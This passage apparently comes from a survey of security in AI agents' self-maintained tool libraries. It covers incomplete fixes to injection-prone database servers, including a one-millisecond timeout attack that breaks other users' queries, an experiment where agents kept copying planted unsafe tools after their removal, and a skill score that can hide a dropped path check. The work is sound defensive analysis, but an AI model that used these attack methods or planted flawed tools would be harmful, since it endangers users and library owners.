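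A repair can also be incomplete. Datadog Security Labs recommends that the PostgreSQL server connect through a database account that isn't allowed to delete anything, but found that this leaves another attack open. An attacker can end the transaction and set a time limit of one millisecond on later queries. The server reuses its database connections, so other users' queries then fail too. Datadog's patch therefore prevents a query from running more than one command and closes the connection after each use.

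Some repairs can block legitimate work. Trend Micro suggests a quick patch for the SQLite server that lets callers send values separately from the database command and rejects any command containing a semicolon. If an agent still puts a customer's text directly into the command, the patch will reject a harmless message that contains a semicolon but may accept an attack that doesn't need one.

Self-maintained libraries face the same problem whenever an agent edits a skill. SkillGen, another system in Li's survey, evaluates each new skill by its net effect, counting both the tasks it fixes and those it newly breaks. This could be misleading for security, because a rewrite that fixed ten ordinary failures but removed one path check would look like an improvement. A failed security test should therefore block a change no matter how many other tasks improve.

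The model may also write the flaw again, which is especially likely during a recall, when the agent needs an archive tool and the search no longer returns one. The agent could then store a new tool with the same mistake before the owner has finished repairing the old ones. To prevent this, the library could return a notice that `unpack_archive` is under repair and hold any new archive tool until it passes the regression test. The test would still be useful after the recall, since agents in Wu and colleagues' experiment kept imitating the copies in three of the six libraries after the planted tools were removed.

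Repairing a private library takes less effort than repairing public code. Akhoundali and colleagues prepared patches for the copied file server and notified projects that used it, but only 14% of those projects fixed it. The owner of a private library can repair all four unsafe tools in one session, without having to find a maintainer, explain the danger or wait for an answer. But if the owner has published `restore_snapshot`, each person who installed it has a separate copy, and the owner depends on them to update it.
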